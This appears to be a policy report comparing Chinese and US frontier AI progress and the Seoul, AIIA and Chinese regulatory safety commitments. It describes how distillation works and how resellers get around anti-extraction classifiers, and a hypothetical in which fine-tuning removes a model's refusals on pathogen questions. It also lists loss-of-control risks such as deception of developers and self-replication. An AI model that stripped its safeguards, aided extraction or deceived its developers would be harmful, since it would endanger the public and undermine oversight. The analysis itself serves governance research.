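Zhipu and MiniMax, which signed the Seoul commitments, have the longest lags in the table. The newest model that Epoch AI lists from 01.AI, the third Chinese signatory, dates from March 2024. So the Chinese developers with the most capable models have not signed.

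### Why the estimates differ

Published estimates of the overall lag are mostly a little higher than the figures for Qwen and Kimi. Epoch AI puts the average since 2023 at seven months, with a range of four to 14. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, gives six to seven months, and 80,000 Hours gives about six and a half.

Much of the difference comes from when the lag is measured. On 15 July 2026 the best Chinese model in Epoch AI's data was Qwen3.7-Max, whose score a US model had first reached on 11 December 2025, a lag of about seven months. Moonshot released Kimi K3 the next day, and the lag fell to 4.4 months. No Chinese developer had released a better model by 1 September, so the lag had grown to almost six months. Measuring on the day of a strong release gives the lowest figure, while an average over a longer period includes the months between such releases.

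The estimated lag can also depend on the method. In a comparison of open-weight and closed models since January 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed by four months on average, and by 8 points. At the frontier's long-run average of 14 points a year, 8 points would be nearly seven months. The two methods give different results when the frontier rises faster than that average. The top score climbed from 155.1 in December 2025 to 161.7 in April 2026, a pace of about 18 points a year.

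The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's model-testing body, judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the leading American models. It tested cybersecurity, software development, mathematics, natural science and abstract reasoning, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. The ECI gives a very similar estimate, which should ease any suspicion that an American agency understated a Chinese model. The April version of DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 149.2, a level OpenAI had reached with GPT-5 eight and a half months earlier. DeepSeek wasn't the leading Chinese developer on the ECI at the time, so its lag is a poor guide to that of China as a whole.

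The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) puts the gap on cyber tasks at four to seven months, which overlaps with the general estimates. The lower end may reflect how heavily finding and exploiting software flaws depends on programming. ChinaTalk argues that Chinese developers are closest to the Americans in agentic coding. A general index also includes subjects in which they are further behind. For safety, the cyber figure may be more useful because it concerns a capability that governments worry about.

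The gap looks smaller when expressed as a percentage. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index put the top American and Chinese models only 2.7% apart. A gap of that size can still mean a lag of several months. Kimi K3's ECI was about 3% lower than Claude Fable 5's, a difference that represents more than four months of progress at the frontier.

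### Chips and export controls

Chinese models lag mainly because their developers are short of computing power. 80,000 Hours reports that the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China. The gap in what companies can use is smaller because Chinese companies also use American chips, including some that they rent abroad. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that the leading American companies have access to roughly 16 times as much computing power as the leading Chinese ones.

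Export controls affect Chinese chip production at two points. Only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that make the most advanced chips, and the American and Dutch governments have blocked sales of these machines to China since 2019. AI chips also need very fast memory, which American rules have kept from Chinese buyers since December 2024 and which Chinese factories cannot make in sufficient quantity. 80,000 Hours reports that Huawei, China's leading chip designer, used Chinese-made memory in only about 16% of its AI chips in 2026 and relied on stockpiles, smuggling and slower substitutes for the rest.

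Chinese developers therefore depend on Nvidia, and 80,000 Hours expects American chips to supply about two-thirds of China's AI computing power at the end of 2027. Some of the trade is legal. In January 2026 the US government approved sales of the H200, one of Nvidia's top chips, but the Chinese government told its AI companies to hold off buying it, to protect Chinese chipmakers. Companies then bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards, which are made for games and design and fall just below the export limits. Others smuggle chips, and one network moved, or tried to move, at least $160 million worth, some with their Nvidia labels replaced by those of an invented brand.

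Renting chips abroad is the largest channel for Chinese companies, because the rules on selling chips to China do not stop them from using the same chips in foreign data centres. Tencent has a deal to rent top chips from the American company Oracle, and ByteDance runs a cluster of Nvidia's best chips in Norway. Most of the rented capacity is in Malaysia and Singapore. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives holding training data, because sending it over the internet could have taken months.

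Alibaba is also trying to replace Nvidia's chips with its own. Its subsidiary T-Head introduced the Zhenwu M890 in May 2026 and says it performs three times as well as its predecessor, according to Zawya's *Alibaba Announces Comprehensive Full-Stack AI Upgrade for the Agentic Era*. Alibaba joins 128 of these processors in one server rack and sells access to them through its cloud service in China. The chips give Alibaba some protection against tighter controls, but T-Head's comparison with its earlier chip does not show how the M890 performs against Nvidia's.

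China's other resources do little to make up for its shortage of advanced chips. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, notes that China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States but cannot turn it into AI computing power without advanced chips and memory. China also trains many excellent researchers, yet of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. Qian puts salaries at Chinese labs at about an eighth of American ones and adds that a shortage of compute gives researchers less freedom to try out ideas.

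### Distillation and following the leader

A compute shortage of this size should have left Chinese models further behind than they are. IFP estimates from the historical relation between compute and capability that a 16-fold compute advantage gives a lead of about 13 months. It credits distillation, training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model, with closing roughly half of that gap.

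To distil a model, a developer sends it a very large number of questions or tasks, records the answers, and trains its own model to reproduce them. The answers are most useful when they include the reasoning, because the weaker model can then learn the steps as well as the result. This saves a great deal of compute, since the stronger model's developer has already done the trial and error.

Anthropic has accused several Chinese companies of doing this to Claude without permission. In February 2026 it reported about 16 million exchanges by Chinese developers, of which roughly 13 million came from MiniMax and focused on agentic coding. In September it attributed 151 million exchanges to Alibaba alone, aimed at software engineering and long tasks, according to ChinaTalk. 80,000 Hours says these took place over three months, or about 1.7 million exchanges a day. Anthropic also accused Xiaomi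 of harvesting customers' coding sessions. Anthropic competes with these companies. Outsiders cannot readily check its attribution of the traffic, and they cannot tell from the number of exchanges how much Qwen improved as a result.

American developers have made distillation harder. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and use classifiers to detect extraction attempts. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that such measures have cut the data harvested by 90–99%. At OpenAI, testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning has fallen from 54% to less than 1%. These too are the companies' own figures. ChinaTalk describes ways around the defences. Resellers offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some also sell their users' prompts and answers as training data. Coding is especially difficult to protect. When a model edits a file or runs a test on a customer's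 computer, the customer can see each action even if the reasoning behind it is hidden.

Developers that trail by a few months have advantages besides distillation. They can read about techniques that already work and buy training data and practice environments for a fraction of what the first buyer paid. ChinaTalk calls this "drafting", after the way a cyclist saves energy by riding behind another.

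If 16 times the compute is worth 13 months, as IFP's figures imply, each of the four doublings is worth about three and a quarter months. IFP estimates that distillation saves Chinese developers about 6.5 months, as much as they would gain from two doublings, or four times as many chips. ChinaTalk adds those 6.5 months to the observed lag of six to seven months and concludes that without following the United States, China would be about 13 to 14 months behind.

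This estimate assumes, among other things, that the past relation between compute and capability still holds at a ratio as large as 16, and that Chinese developers do not get more out of each chip than American ones. If they do, part of the 6.5 months comes from their own engineering. DeepSeek has found important efficiencies, but Anson Ho of Epoch AI argues that companies with little compute have no particular reason to find such improvements faster, because they can run fewer experiments. The direct evidence on distillation is also thin. IFP relied partly on experiments that DeepSeek published with R1, which may be a poor guide to what Alibaba could gain from Claude in 2026. According to ChinaTalk, the true benefit of following is somewhat larger than 6.5 months, because IFP counted only distillation. The figure of 13 to 14 months is a rough indication that Chinese developers would be considerably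 further behind on their own.

### Capability and reach

Much of Alibaba's importance comes from how many other developers build on its Qwen models, which don't have to be at the frontier to be influential. Qwen is the most downloaded open-weight family in the world, and Alibaba publishes it in many sizes. In August 2026, Qwen 3.8 27B, which has 27 billion parameters, scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis index, one point below both GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.7 trillion (Willison, 2026, *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*). A small company that can't afford the hardware for those larger models can run the Qwen one.

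Alibaba released the 27B model under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that allows commercial use and modification. For the much larger Qwen3.8-Max, providers of model services or coding assistants with annual revenue above $50 million need a separate agreement, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*. Alibaba thus gives away its small models on generous terms and tries to earn money from the large ones. It did not release the weights of Qwen4-Max at all.

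Researchers measure reach in several ways, which give different results. Download counts indicate interest, but they include automated downloads and people who try a model once. Derivative models, the modified versions that developers upload to Hugging Face, are better evidence that others build on a model family, though many have hardly any users. OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to models from many companies, publishes each model's share of its traffic. This measures actual use, but mainly by developers who like to switch between models. It leaves out people who run Qwen on their own machines or use Hy inside one of Tencent's apps.

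For Tencent, its own apps matter most. It put Hy3 into its chatbot Yuanbao, its coding tool CodeBuddy and other products. Tencent said that average daily use, measured in tokens (the pieces of text a model processes), had grown twentyfold since the preview, according to The Standard's *Tencent’s Hunyuan releases Hy3, available on WorkBuddy and more*. The announcement did not give the starting level, so the growth could be from a small base.

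Alibaba can also earn money from Qwen through its cloud business. Exame reports that developers can use Qwen4-Max from the United States, Germany, Japan, Singapore, Hong Kong and mainland China, at an international price of $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, wants 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity worldwide by 2032. Chinese developers' models are widely used, but so far they have brought in little revenue compared with those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Even ByteDance's Doubao has fewer than half as many users in a month as ChatGPT has in a week.

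How widely a model is used affects safety in ways that capability scores do not measure. Alibaba's decisions about what to filter out of a Qwen model's training data, including any careless ones, also affect the products that other companies build on the model.

### Tencent's rebuilt model line

Tencent's low score in April 2026 came as the company was starting to rebuild its AI development. In December 2025 it reorganised its AI research, set up departments for AI infrastructure, AI data and data-computing platforms, and made Yao Shunyu, a Tsinghua graduate who had worked at OpenAI, its chief AI scientist. Soon after he arrived, Yao had the existing training framework completely rebuilt, according to 김 (2026), in *텐센트, 차세대 AI 모델 'Hy3' 정식 공개*.

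The first result was the Hy3 preview, which Tencent released on 23 April, followed by the finished model on 6 July. Hy3 has 295 billion parameters but uses only 21 billion at a time. This design, called a mixture of experts, saves compute by sending each piece of text through a few specialised parts of the network. Tencent attributed the improvements in the final version to better data and more reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for success. It said Hy3 matched leading models two to five times its size.

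Hy4 is much larger. Its preview has 770 billion parameters, about 49 billion of them active for any request, according to The Indian Express' *China’s Tencent releases new open-source AI model for coding, research tasks*. Tencent admitted that the preview sometimes spent too long on complex questions and checked its answers too often. It announced the finished Hy4 on 4 November and released the weights on 20 November, according to TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context* (2026). The model can take in a million tokens at once, about four times as many as Hy3.

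Tencent went from a reorganisation to two generations of models in less than a year. That speed is impressive, but it is better evidence of Tencent's resources and priorities than of its distance from the frontier. Independent scores for Hy4 on the same benchmark version as Qwen4-Max and the best American models would be much better evidence of that distance than the company's comparison with Kimi K3.

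### What benchmarks miss

Developers choose which results to publish, and their choice can make a model look better than it is. Moonshot's announcement of Kimi K3 included 35 benchmarks. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). On the ECI, K3 is slightly below Opus 4.8 and nearly four points, or about three months of progress, below GPT-5.6 Sol. Moonshot's published results could all be accurate, since it may have worked hardest on the skills that its chosen benchmarks measure.

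A developer can also tune a model to a public test, or the test questions can end up in the model's training data. Private tests guard against this because developers have not seen the questions. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse on private tests than DeepSeek's own technical report suggested. American companies face the same temptation, so this skews the comparison between the countries only if one side gives in to it more.

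Scores also reveal little about how much time and computation a model used. Qwen3.8 Max gained 468 points over its predecessor on GDPval-AA, a benchmark of office and professional tasks. According to The Decoder, it did so partly by taking 64 steps per task instead of 14, and the amount of text it had to read grew fifteenfold. On version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index, it needed 43 minutes per task, while the median for comparable models was under 12. That may be fine for an overnight job but too slow for someone waiting for an answer.

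The largest omission is probably the models that companies have not released. Epoch AI dates a model from its public release, but Anthropic and OpenAI often use their best models internally for months beforehand, while ChinaTalk cites evidence that Chinese developers tend to rush theirs out. ChinaTalk therefore adds two months to the American lead, a personal estimate by the writer that would bring Epoch AI's seven-month average to about nine. The longer lag is the better guide to how far ahead American research is. The shorter one is more useful for judging when a capability will be available for download, since attackers and ordinary users can only work with released models.

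## What the Seoul commitments and the Chinese pledges say

A company that signs the Seoul commitments promises to decide in advance which risks it will not accept, and to hold back any model that poses them. Alibaba and Tencent have signed only the Chinese AIIA commitments, which overlap with the Seoul text on testing, staffing and openness but do not include a promise to hold back such models.

### The Seoul commitments step by step

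The text that the UK government published has eight numbered paragraphs and applies only to frontier models. A signatory has to take five main steps:

1. It assesses a model's risks before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. The assessment covers what the model can do, where people will use it, how they might misuse it, and how well the safeguards work.
2. It sets thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable, explains how it chose them, and gives examples of situations that would cross them. It then monitors how close each model comes.
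3. It explains how it will keep risks below the thresholds, for instance by changing a model's behaviour or by protecting unreleased weights from theft.
4. It sets out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. It may go on only if it judges that the remaining risk, after safeguards, is below the threshold. If no safeguard achieves this, it must not develop or deploy the model at all.
5. It publishes a safety framework on severe risks, which was due by the Paris summit of February 2025, and reports publicly on how it carries out its promises.

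The second step is the weak point, because each company chooses its own thresholds. Two signatories could find the same capability in their models, and one could release its model while the other withholds its own, without either violating the commitments. The text requires that it be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold, so "serious harm to society" would be too vague a threshold. But a company could still set a precise threshold so high that no model would reach it for years.

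Companies should also seek advice on thresholds from trusted outsiders, including their home governments "as appropriate", and should respect the international agreements those governments have joined. For Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, the home government is China's. Signatories may keep commercially sensitive or dangerous details out of their public reports, but should share them with trusted bodies such as their home government. A Chinese signatory could therefore comply by giving its most sensitive test results to the Chinese government and not to the British government.

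The definition of frontier AI leaves another gap because it covers only models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". The best Chinese models trail the American ones by several months, so a Chinese signatory could argue that the commitments do not apply to it. That literal reading would exempt nearly every developer except the leading one, which can hardly be what the signatories meant.

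### The AIIA commitments and their signatories

China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance launched its own AI Safety Commitments on 24 December 2024, according to Concordia AI. The English text in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, ends with a list of the 17 companies that signed first:

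- the internet companies Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, Ant Group and ByteDance (through its cloud business, Volcano Engine);
- the start-ups DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI;
- the older AI specialists SenseTime, Megvii, iFlytek and Fourth Paradigm;
- the telecoms and security companies Huawei, China Mobile, China Telecom's AI subsidiary and 360 Security.

In AGORA's translation of the list, DeepSeek appears as "DeepQuest" and 01.AI as "Zero One Everything". The list includes all three Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments, but not Moonshot or StepFun.

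*DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that the drafters of the Seoul commitments approached Chinese companies before the summit. It does not name the companies. At least some Chinese developers therefore had the chance to sign the international text before the Chinese pledges existed.

The AIIA commitments are voluntary too, but Singer gives two reasons to take them seriously. First, CAICT, which leads the alliance, belongs to the industry ministry, and Chinese industry pledges usually follow government priorities. Second, the alliance's working groups made recommendations in 2019 and 2020 and drew up a joint pledge, and these became the basis for China's regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

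CAICT also asked the signatories to report by 15 March 2025 on how they were carrying out the new commitments, including how they had organised their safety teams and which datasets they used for safety tests. According to Concordia AI, it encouraged them to share their risk evaluation methods and referred them to the safety frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic. So the organisers knew the Western frameworks well, even though their own text did not require signatories to have one.

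### The two texts compared

Roman numerals in the table refer to the numbered paragraphs of each text. Seoul entries without a numeral come from that text's introduction. In red-teaming, testers act as attackers and try to make a model do harmful things.

| Subject | Seoul commitments (May 2024) | AIIA commitments (December 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams | Assign roles, responsibilities and enough resources (VI) | Name a leader for AI safety and set up specialised teams (I) |
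| Risk over the life cycle | Assess before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training (I) | Manage risk throughout development and deployment (I) |
| Red-teaming | Internal and external, for severe and novel threats | Before each release or update, with priority for reliability in fields such as healthcare, finance and law (II) |
| Data protection | No general duty | Detect poisoned training data, encrypt operational data and restrict access to it (III) |
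| Infrastructure security | Protect unreleased weights against hackers and insiders | Monitor systems, simulate attacks on them and prepare for incidents (IV) |
| Transparency | Publish a safety framework and report on its implementation (VII); report capabilities and limitations | Disclose safety measures, capabilities, limitations and potential risks (V) |
| Research | Study societal risks; improve methods of risk assessment (V) | Study bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots (VI) |
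| Open-source release | No specific clause | Adopt "appropriate safety measures" (I) |
| Thresholds | Define when a severe risk becomes intolerable (II) | Define "realistic" risk baselines (I) |
| When risk is too high | Follow a set process; do not develop or deploy if the risk stays above the threshold (IV) | Have processes for mitigating risk; no duty to stop (I) |
| Outside checks | Consider outside evaluations (I); explain what part outsiders play, if any (VIII) | Accept oversight by "all stakeholders" (introduction) |
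| Marking AI-generated content | Help users to recognise AI-generated audio and images | No clause |

Singer thinks the Seoul commitments directly inspired the Chinese text, and the wording supports him. For example, signatories of both promise to disclose a model's capabilities, limitations and suitable uses. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) goes further, saying the Chinese commitments closely mirror the Seoul ones. That description is fair for red-teaming, transparency and safety teams, but misleading for thresholds and the promise to stop, which are the core of the Seoul text.

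The Chinese text is stronger in some places. It has much more detail on securing data and computer systems, and Singer notes that it has a specific line on open-source releases, where Chinese developers are especially competitive. The Seoul text has no such line, although Meta and Mistral, two of its original signatories, were known for publishing model weights.

### Thresholds and the duty to stop

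The "risk baselines" in the first AIIA commitment are the closest Chinese counterpart to Seoul's thresholds. The Chinese phrase is nearer to "baselines that fit actual needs". The commitment does not require a company to publish its baseline, explain it, connect it with severe risks or hold back a model that fails to meet it, though a company could choose to treat the baseline as a limit on what it releases.

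The testing clause has a similar gap. It prioritizes a model's understanding, reasoning and decisions, and its performance in ordinary fields such as education and finance. A company that thoroughly tested whether its model gives sound medical advice could keep this commitment without ever testing whether the model helps someone make a biological weapon. Under the Seoul commitments, by contrast, testers should look for severe threats.

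CAICT returned to the subject in January 2026. Its *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report on safety governance in the AI industry, recommends that developers adopt criteria for how much frontier risk they will accept, which is close to a Seoul threshold. CAICT's example, however, is OpenAI, which it describes as deploying only models rated medium risk or lower. The same passage cites Alibaba as an example of compliance in areas such as personal information and intellectual property. CAICT would probably have preferred a Chinese example of frontier-risk criteria if it had known a good one.

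The same report summarises the Seoul commitments as a promise to complete specified tests before release. This summary leaves out the thresholds and the promise to stop, which makes the Seoul and Chinese pledges look more alike than they are.

### The revision of July 2025 and the dispute about it

On 26 July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, CAICT's president Yu Xiaohui presented a revised version, the China AI Security and Safety Commitments Framework. It is a list of seven commitments, not a safety framework in the sense of a single developer's document. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) found that the first five commitments were the same as in December.

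The sixth commitment changed most. Companies would now assess how people might abuse AI in frontier fields and prevent abuse in "high-risk scenarios", which the text does not define. Yu warned at the same session that people could misuse advanced AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so CAICT had concrete dangers in mind that it left out of the text. The revision is better on misuse, but it dropped the reference to agents and robots, and with it the phrase "uncontrollable elements", the original's only allusion to loss of control.

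A seventh commitment, on international cooperation, is for companies to take part in global discussions of AI safety and share their experience of assessing and reducing risks.

AI Frontiers treats the revision as a second round of commitments and calls DeepSeek conspicuously absent from it. One objection to the article was that the new text was only a follow-up work plan, which companies had naturally not signed yet. On this view, DeepSeek had not backed out of anything, and it and other large companies had recently reported how they were carrying out the original commitments.

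CAICT's own announcement, *中国人工智能安全承诺框架* (2025), resolves much of the dispute. CAICT launched the revised text with Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Lab and another government think tank, in the name of CnAISDA's members. The announcement doesn't list company signatures, so the absence of DeepSeek, like that of Alibaba and Tencent, is no sign that it refused. "Work plan" is also a poor description of the text, which makes seven general commitments without setting tasks or dates. The nearest thing to a plan is a paragraph in which CAICT promises to work with the signatory companies on disclosures and tests.

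Part of the confusion probably comes from a website that CAICT and the alliance launched at about the same time, which listed five additional signatories: the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the security companies Sangfor and Qi An-Xin, and the telecoms manufacturer ZTE. Concordia AI reports these additions alongside the revised text, so readers could infer that the companies had signed the new version. But CAICT's 2026 report lists the 22 companies as signatories of the December 2024 commitments. It is unclear whether any company, including Alibaba and Tencent, has accepted the added clauses on misuse and international cooperation.

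### What Alibaba and Tencent reported

According to CAICT, 18 of the signatories disclosed in July 2025 how they were carrying out the six original commitments. CAICT condensed the disclosures into 43 typical practices on subjects such as safety teams, risk baselines, red-teaming and emergency response. Concordia AI found the disclosures fairly generic and learned little from them about any individual company.

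According to CAICT's 2026 report, Alibaba and Tencent have both set up internal bodies for AI safety governance. Alibaba manages risk throughout a product's life cycle and has compliance rules on personal information, content, model safety and intellectual property. Tencent's Zhuque Lab built a tool called AI Infra Guard, which checks 30 kinds of AI software component for known weaknesses. Tencent also keeps an inventory of such components so that it can react to newly discovered flaws.

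These measures fit the AIIA commitments on safety teams and infrastructure, and Tencent's tool addresses a real problem. CAICT describes how Ollama, a popular program for running models such as DeepSeek's on one's own computer, could let strangers connect without a password. But none of the practices CAICT attributes to Alibaba or Tencent addresses the risk of a model helping with weapons or escaping its operators' control. CAICT thanks both companies for their guidance and support in preparing the report, which is therefore not an independent assessment of them.

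### The Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI framework

The closest Chinese equivalent of a Western safety framework is the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab and the safety organisation Concordia AI published during the 2025 World AI Conference. It is a guide for any developer of general-purpose models. It covers the whole process of managing severe risks, from identifying them and setting thresholds to testing, mitigation and internal governance.

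The framework sets early warning indicators, which show that a model is approaching a dangerous capability, and red lines, which mark risks that developers should not accept. Zhou Bowen, the laboratory's director, had proposed similar yellow and red lines a year earlier, along with the principle that safety should improve in proportion to capability. The framework's lines cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and large-scale persuasion and manipulation. They also cover several forms of loss of control: AI research that runs without human control, deception of developers, self-replication, and collusion between systems. The AIIA commitments contain no comparable list of risks.

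The two organisations also applied the framework in a technical report, testing 18 advanced models for signs that they had crossed the early warning indicators or red lines. AI Frontiers calls this a significant step for China, where researchers had previously done little work on deception or the spread of chemical and biological weapons. It adds that Shanghai AI Lab used Inspect, UK AISI's testing software.

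The framework has the thresholds that the AIIA commitments lack, but it does not bind Alibaba, Tencent or any other company unless they adopt it. Concordia AI, which helped write the framework and had every reason to mention an adopter, named none in its account of the launch. It is unclear whether any developer has adopted it since. Shanghai AI Lab can test other companies' models once they are available, as it did with the 18, but it cannot stop a company from releasing one.

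### Companies' own frameworks

Zhipu is the only Chinese developer said to have published a safety framework, and sources disagree about whether it has. The Future of Life Institute is an American non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology. Its 2025 table, *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024*, lists Zhipu's framework as published, with implementation in progress, and gives OpenAI the same rating. AI Frontiers wrote that year that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the Seoul commitments. METR counted no Chinese company among those with a published frontier safety policy in December 2025.

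METR's count is the later one, so the dates do not explain the disagreement. The organisations may have applied different standards. If a company describes its safety process in public without stating any thresholds, one observer might count this as a framework and another might not. The Future of Life Institute's table gives no details of what Zhipu published. A framework that meets the Seoul text would be easy to recognise, because it would state when a risk becomes intolerable and what Zhipu would then do.

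The Future of Life Institute lists Alibaba and DeepSeek as non-signatories and does not cover Tencent. Neither Alibaba nor Tencent is known to have published its own frontier-risk framework, and Tencent's system cards for Hy4 are not a substitute for one.

Several Chinese companies have nevertheless taken steps that no pledge specifically required. In September 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* reported a staged release of Zhipu's GLM-5.3, and in October it reported a new safety department at ByteDance and limits on using Moonshot's Kimi for cyberattacks. Moonshot was not among the 22 signatories of the AIIA commitments. A company can reverse such steps more easily than a published framework, because it has not said when it would have to repeat them.

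### The agent pacts of 2026

In July 2026 the China Internet Association released a pact that aims to standardise how AI agents collect, process and use personal data. An agent that books a trip or answers email may need access to a person's messages, calendar and payment details. The pact's first signatories were Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, ByteDance's Volcano Engine and 27 other internet companies, according to TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026).

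CAICT and 19 other founding organisations launched a broader pact on 4 November at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei and Xiaomi were among the founders, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026). Four of the pact's eight measures concern protection: ways to verify agents, defences against attacks, internal governance, and users' rights. The other four promote the use of agents by connecting networks, making systems compatible, bringing agents into industry and widening access. The companies promised to lead in carrying out the measures and to accept oversight from industry associations and the public.

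Loss of control is also most likely to become a practical problem with agents, because they act without a person approving every step. Verification could help trace a misbehaving agent to its operator, and internal governance could include rules for shutting it down. ChinaTechNews's summary of the November pact does not mention such rules, or a level of risk at which a company must withdraw an agent. The two pacts show that Alibaba and Tencent readily sign voluntary promises at home, including some about new technology, but the pacts do not fill the gap that the AIIA commitments leave on severe risks.

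### A dangerous capability in an open-weight model

A hypothetical case shows how much these differences matter. Suppose a laboratory plans to publish the weights of a model it has trained. It first asks the model 100 questions about producing a dangerous pathogen. The model has learned to refuse such requests and gives useful help on only two. The testers then train it further on a few hundred examples until it stops refusing, as an attacker would do with downloaded weights. It now gives useful help on 60 of the questions.

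Suppose the laboratory has signed the Seoul commitments and its framework sets the threshold at five useful answers out of 100. If it offers the model only through its own servers, it can keep the refusals in place, watch for suspicious users and block them. The relevant result is then two, so it may deploy the model. If it publishes the weights, anyone can remove the refusals, so the relevant result is 60. The Seoul text requires a signatory to consider foreseeable misuse and the context of deployment, and to judge the risk that remains after safeguards. The laboratory therefore cannot publish these weights under the commitments, even though the text has no clause on open weights.

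The laboratory could still sell access to the model and keep the weights to itself, although it would then have to guard them against theft. It could also remove the dangerous material from the training data and retrain the model, much as Tencent did with hacking material for Hy4. It would then need to repeat the whole test, including the attempt to restore the missing skill through further training. If the result fell to four, the laboratory could publish the weights.

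A result of four useful answers, against a threshold of five, would leave little room for error. Better tools and training methods might raise the result to 20 a year later, when the weights were already on thousands of computers. The laboratory could keep monitoring the risk, as the Seoul text requires, but could no longer do much about it. A cautious signatory would therefore set a lower threshold for open weights, say two useful answers. The Seoul text allows thresholds that depend on the form of deployment but does not require them.

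The laboratory might argue that publishing its model adds little danger because a similar one is already available for download. This argument is sometimes good, and the Seoul text permits thresholds based on estimates of risk, which could take existing models into account. But it doesn't work for the best open-weight model in the world, because attackers can't download an equally good one elsewhere. The argument also lets one careless release make it easier for every later developer to justify its own.

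Now suppose the laboratory has signed only the AIIA commitments, as Alibaba and Tencent have. It has tested the model before release, as promised, and must also take "appropriate safety measures" for an open-source release and inform the public of potential risks. It could train the model to refuse dangerous requests, forbid misuse in the licence, add a warning to the documentation, and publish the weights. On a plain reading, it would have kept its commitments even though its own testers had shown that an attacker could remove the refusals. Withholding such a model is arguably the only appropriate measure, but the text neither states this nor names anyone to decide what is appropriate.

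The July 2025 revision gives critics a better argument, because a company that promises to prevent abuse in high-risk scenarios could hardly justify publishing a model it knows can help make a pathogen. But the clause still lacks a threshold, and no company is known to have signed the revision. The Shanghai framework would be more useful to the laboratory because it treats biological risk as a separate category with its own red line.

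CAICT warns in its 2026 report that simple safeguards on the developer's servers are hard to apply to open-source models, and that companies building on someone else's model can add filters but cannot remove the dangers inside it. In July 2025 CAICT launched an initiative on open-source safety with Ant Group, the British Standards Institution and a United Nations agency. Its four principles are safety standards, secure infrastructure, responsible use and international collaboration, according to City News Service's *Open source safety initiatives unveiled as AI agents enter everyday business* (2025). These are too general to help the laboratory decide whether to publish.

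A staged release can reduce the danger somewhat. The laboratory would first offer the model to a small group or on its own servers, and study how people try to misuse it before deciding whether to release the weights. This gives it more evidence before a release it cannot undo, but it still needs a rule for what evidence would make it stop. The Seoul commitments oblige a signatory to write that rule in advance, while the AIIA commitments let a company put off that decision until its model is finished and its competitors are about to release theirs.

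## Rules that bind Chinese developers

A Chinese company must file a chatbot with the internet regulator before opening it to the public, and most of the required tests concern political and social content. No binding Chinese rule requires the company to test whether its model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon. EU law requires developers of the most powerful models, including Chinese developers that offer such models in Europe, to assess severe risks.

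### One chatbot through the filing process

The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, are binding rules for generative AI services offered to the public in China. They would apply to a new public chatbot from Alibaba, for example, but not to a model that Alibaba used only internally. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, is their main enforcer.

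Alibaba first tests the chatbot itself. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, set pass marks in its *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* of February 2024, and a national standard on similar lines followed in 2025. Under the 2024 document, the process runs roughly as follows:

1. Staff check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data by hand. At least 96% must be acceptable.
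2. Alibaba draws at least 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 or more, which covers 31 risks. The chatbot must answer at least 90% of them acceptably.
3. Alibaba asks at least 300 questions that the chatbot should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95%. It then asks at least 300 that the chatbot should answer, and it may refuse no more than 5%.
4. Alibaba submits the results to the CAC's provincial office, which runs its own checks and passes the file to the CAC in Beijing.

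A chatbot that refuses every question about politics would fail the second half of step three. The 31 risks fall into five groups: content contrary to "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial violations, infringement of other people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive uses such as medicine. None of the groups covers a model's ability to help someone make a weapon.

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment says in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* that developers give the CAC accounts and API access so that officials can test their models. At least in the past, he says, developers have not had to hand over the weights.

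In 2023, companies held back models for three to six months while regulators wrote the rules and worked through the first applications. Sheehan calls those first approvals "essentially licenses". Approval has since become more like registration. A developer still has to run and submit the tests, which takes many hours of staff time, but it can generally expect to release its model. The CAC can still delay a launch, so the change is mainly in how it uses that power.

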